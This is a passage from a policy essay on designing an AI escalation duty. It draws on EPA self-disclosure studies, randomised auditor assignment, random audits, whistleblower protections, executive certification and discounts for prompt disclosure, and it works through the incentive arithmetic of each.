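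The calculation is different for an escalation duty, because reporting costs a company money through delay. In the illustrative case, the delay costs $400 million, twice the expected penalty for silence. A discount on the penalty can't close that gap, since a company that refers its model on time owes no penalty. The law has to shorten the delay or make silence more expensive.

### What companies disclosed to the EPA

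The EPA's Audit Policy began in 1995. A company qualifies if it finds a violation, reports it within 21 days (originally 10) and corrects it within 60 days. The EPA then waives all of the punitive part of the fine if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, and three-quarters of that part otherwise. The company still pays whatever it gained by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

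Pfaff and colleagues compared the violations that companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those in the EPA's ordinary enforcement cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations and 17.0 percent of those in enforcement cases. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 for disclosed violations, $17,800 in the EPA's own administrative cases, and $527,236 in cases that went to court.

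Companies therefore confessed mostly to small things, but this doesn't prove that they hid large ones. The policy's exclusion of serious harm would itself produce some of the difference. Its discount also favours paperwork violations, as a short calculation shows. Let F be the whole fine, x the share of it that is punitive, and p the chance that the EPA finds the violation anyway. A company that reports pays F(1 − x), and one that stays silent expects to pay pF. Reporting is cheaper when:

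pF > F(1 − x), or x > 1 − p

The size of the fine doesn't affect whether reporting saves a company money. If p is 20 percent, reporting saves money only when more than 80 percent of the fine is punitive. A company saves little by failing to file a form, so nearly all of that fine is punitive. It may save a great deal by running a plant without proper pollution controls, and the discount doesn't cover the part of the fine that recovers those savings. The researchers could not test this explanation because the EPA's data did not separate the two parts of each fine.

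Reporting violations have remained common under the policy. According to the National Law Review, more than 10,000 organisations have disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities since 1995, and about 55 percent of these violations concerned a law on emergency planning and chemical reporting.

Stafford also examined whether disclosing a violation leads to fewer inspections. The study covered about 631,000 hazardous-waste facilities, of which 325 disclosed a violation in 2001. Disclosure reduced the chance of an inspection the next year by about four-fifths on average. For a typical facility with recent violations, the estimated chance fell from 15.3 percent to less than 0.1 percent. A company could exploit this by disclosing a minor violation as a "red herring" and then breaking a more important rule while inspectors stayed away. This tactic would be rare, since only 5 in 10,000 facilities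 disclosed anything that year, while inspectors found violations at 1 in 100.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found better results under the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry with the same recent record of inspections, violations and enforcement. The full sample had 19,986 facilities. After disclosure, accidental and other one-time releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20 percent relative to the matched facilities, and inspections fell by 17 percent. Both effects came from facilities with clean records. Those with recent violations showed no significant improvement, and inspectors did not visit them less often.

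The two studies reached different conclusions about whether inspectors rewarded facilities with poor records. They covered different laws and used different methods, so both could be right. Neither was a randomised experiment, and managers at the facilities that disclosed may already have been trying to improve.

Researchers agree more about what makes companies come forward. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that companies are most likely to disclose when they fear getting caught. Recent inspections and prosecutions made disclosure more likely. In Stafford's data, facilities that had gone five years without an inspection were less likely to disclose.

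That finding probably applies to AI, because developers share the motive behind it. The number of disclosures is much less transferable. The Audit Policy is voluntary and concerns rules already broken, whereas an escalation duty is compulsory and applies before the harm. A missing form is also easier to recognise than a serious residual risk, which has to be estimated. Correcting a form costs far less than holding back a company's most important product for two months.

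An AI authority would have far fewer sites to watch than the EPA, so it could visit every developer each year. It should not reduce its visits to a company just because that company has made a referral.

### Triggers and evaluators outside the company's control

The surest way to stop a company from manipulating a finding is to trigger the duty by something else, such as a capability test. This would lead to extra reviews of well-protected models, and companies could still train a model to score just below the threshold on the official test. The authority would have to keep part of the test secret and replace it often.

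An outside evaluator with its own duty to refer, like the verifier that would have 72 hours to do so under the FRONTIER Act, makes it harder for a company to stay silent. But this works only if the evaluator doesn't fear losing the client. The Gujarat researchers tested a way to remove that fear by assigning auditors at random to about half of 473 plants and paying them a fixed fee from a central pool. Another team repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

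Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Hiring better people does not explain the improvement, because auditors who worked under both the old and new rules during the same period reported more honestly under the new ones. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together and could not say how much each contributed, so a legislature that adopted only random assignment could not count on the same result.

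Evaluating an AI model is also harder than measuring pollution. A second team can check a pollution reading within weeks, but two careful evaluators may honestly disagree about a model's biological risk. If their pay depended on agreement, they would learn to copy each other. It would be safer to tie their pay to verifiable facts, such as whether a filter was running when they said it was.

Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and requiring them to certify their independence. These are good proposals, but few evaluators are qualified today. If only three can assess a frontier model and one has a conflict of interest, random assignment can choose between only two. Officials could also give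 higher ratings to evaluators who reach the conclusions the officials prefer.

### Audits, records and people who speak up

Random audits raise the chance of detection directly. Suppose the authority re-examines 40 percent of assessments that fall just below the threshold, and recognises a false one three times out of four. The audits then catch 30 percent of false assessments. If other sources independently catch 20 percent, the combined chance is:

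1 − (0.80 × 0.70) = 44%

That is enough to make staying silent unprofitable in the illustrative case. If developers wrote ten such assessments a year, the authority would do four audits. At eight weeks each, the audits would take one team about three-fifths of the year.

If the authority audited only assessments just below the line, companies would soon learn this, and a developer that might have written 0.09 percent could write 0.03 percent instead. The authority should therefore also audit a few assessments far below the line. Regular monitoring seems worth the money. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports research by Jodi Short, which found that self-audits that regulators imposed in settlements did not help, and that monitoring did more than threats to make companies keep their promises.

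An audit is much easier if the company has kept its drafts and any written dissent. Requiring companies to keep these records would add almost nothing to storage costs, but staff who know that an official could read every draft may write less frankly and settle difficult points by telephone. Some American states tried to encourage environmental audits by preventing their use as evidence in court. Stafford found no sign that this protection led to more disclosures, though immunity from civil penalties did. An AI law could bar personal penalties for recording a disagreement. It should also require the final assessment to answer each objection, so that a missing answer is visible even if the argument took place by telephone.

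Whistleblowers can reveal what the company never wrote down. Anthropic proposes requiring developers to give employees and contractors an anonymous internal channel, and banning both retaliation and contracts that restrict reports to the authorities. The authority would have to investigate some mistaken reports, and it would need a secure way to receive dangerous technical details. An anonymous channel may not protect a whistleblower's identity when only six people have seen a test result. Employees who own shares in the company also lose money if their report delays a release.

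The best witness may be someone who helped to write the false assessment. Angelucci and Han point out that self-reporting schemes for companies often protect the employees involved, but that schemes for employees who report are rare. An engineer who changed a rating under pressure has good reason to keep quiet unless the law offers some protection. Too much protection could excuse the person most responsible, so whoever ordered the change should get less.

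Personal certification makes an executive answerable as well as the company. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks, and would face civil penalties for material misrepresentation. Because a company may release several models a year, the executive who signs off each release or other covered step should also certify the assessment behind it. This would make some executives refer harmless models for outside consultation to protect themselves. Others might sign in good faith because their staff had kept bad news from them. The certificate should therefore state that the signatory asked the testers and the outside evaluator for their objections, and should list those objections.

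### Lower penalties for prompt disclosure

A company that has already missed a referral needs a reason to come forward. The US Justice Department offers leniency to companies that promptly disclose their own crimes, but it has rarely explained what "promptly" means. Gaskin (2026), in *What the Enforcement Record Says About ‘Timely’ Disclosure*, examined nearly two dozen enforcement actions. Nine companies received credit for timely disclosure, but the documents gave a measurable period for only two of them. One company's board told the government within two weeks of learning about the problem. The other company disclosed up to three months after first identifying possible misconduct, but within hours of confirming it.

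Some companies that waited to disclose misconduct were reported by someone else first. In one case a former employee emailed the American and Indian authorities before the company came forward, and the company lost its credit for voluntary disclosure and paid $19.6 million. The chemicals company Albemarle took more than nine months to disclose misconduct it had confirmed in one place, which the US Justice Department considered too late. An AI law should set the deadline for referral in days, counted from the first test result that should have led to one.

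The discount for prompt disclosure also has to be the right size. Suppose a company releases a model without the required referral and would owe a $1 billion penalty if caught. Of that, $400 million represents what it gained by skipping the standstill, and $600 million is punishment. If prompt disclosure cancels only the punishment, the company gives up its $400 million gain and ends up no better off than if it had waited. But with a 20 percent chance of detection, staying silent costs it only $200 million on average, so it will not confess until that chance passes 40 percent. Cancelling the whole penalty would bring in more confessions, but it would also let any company skip the standstill, confess afterwards and keep what it gained.
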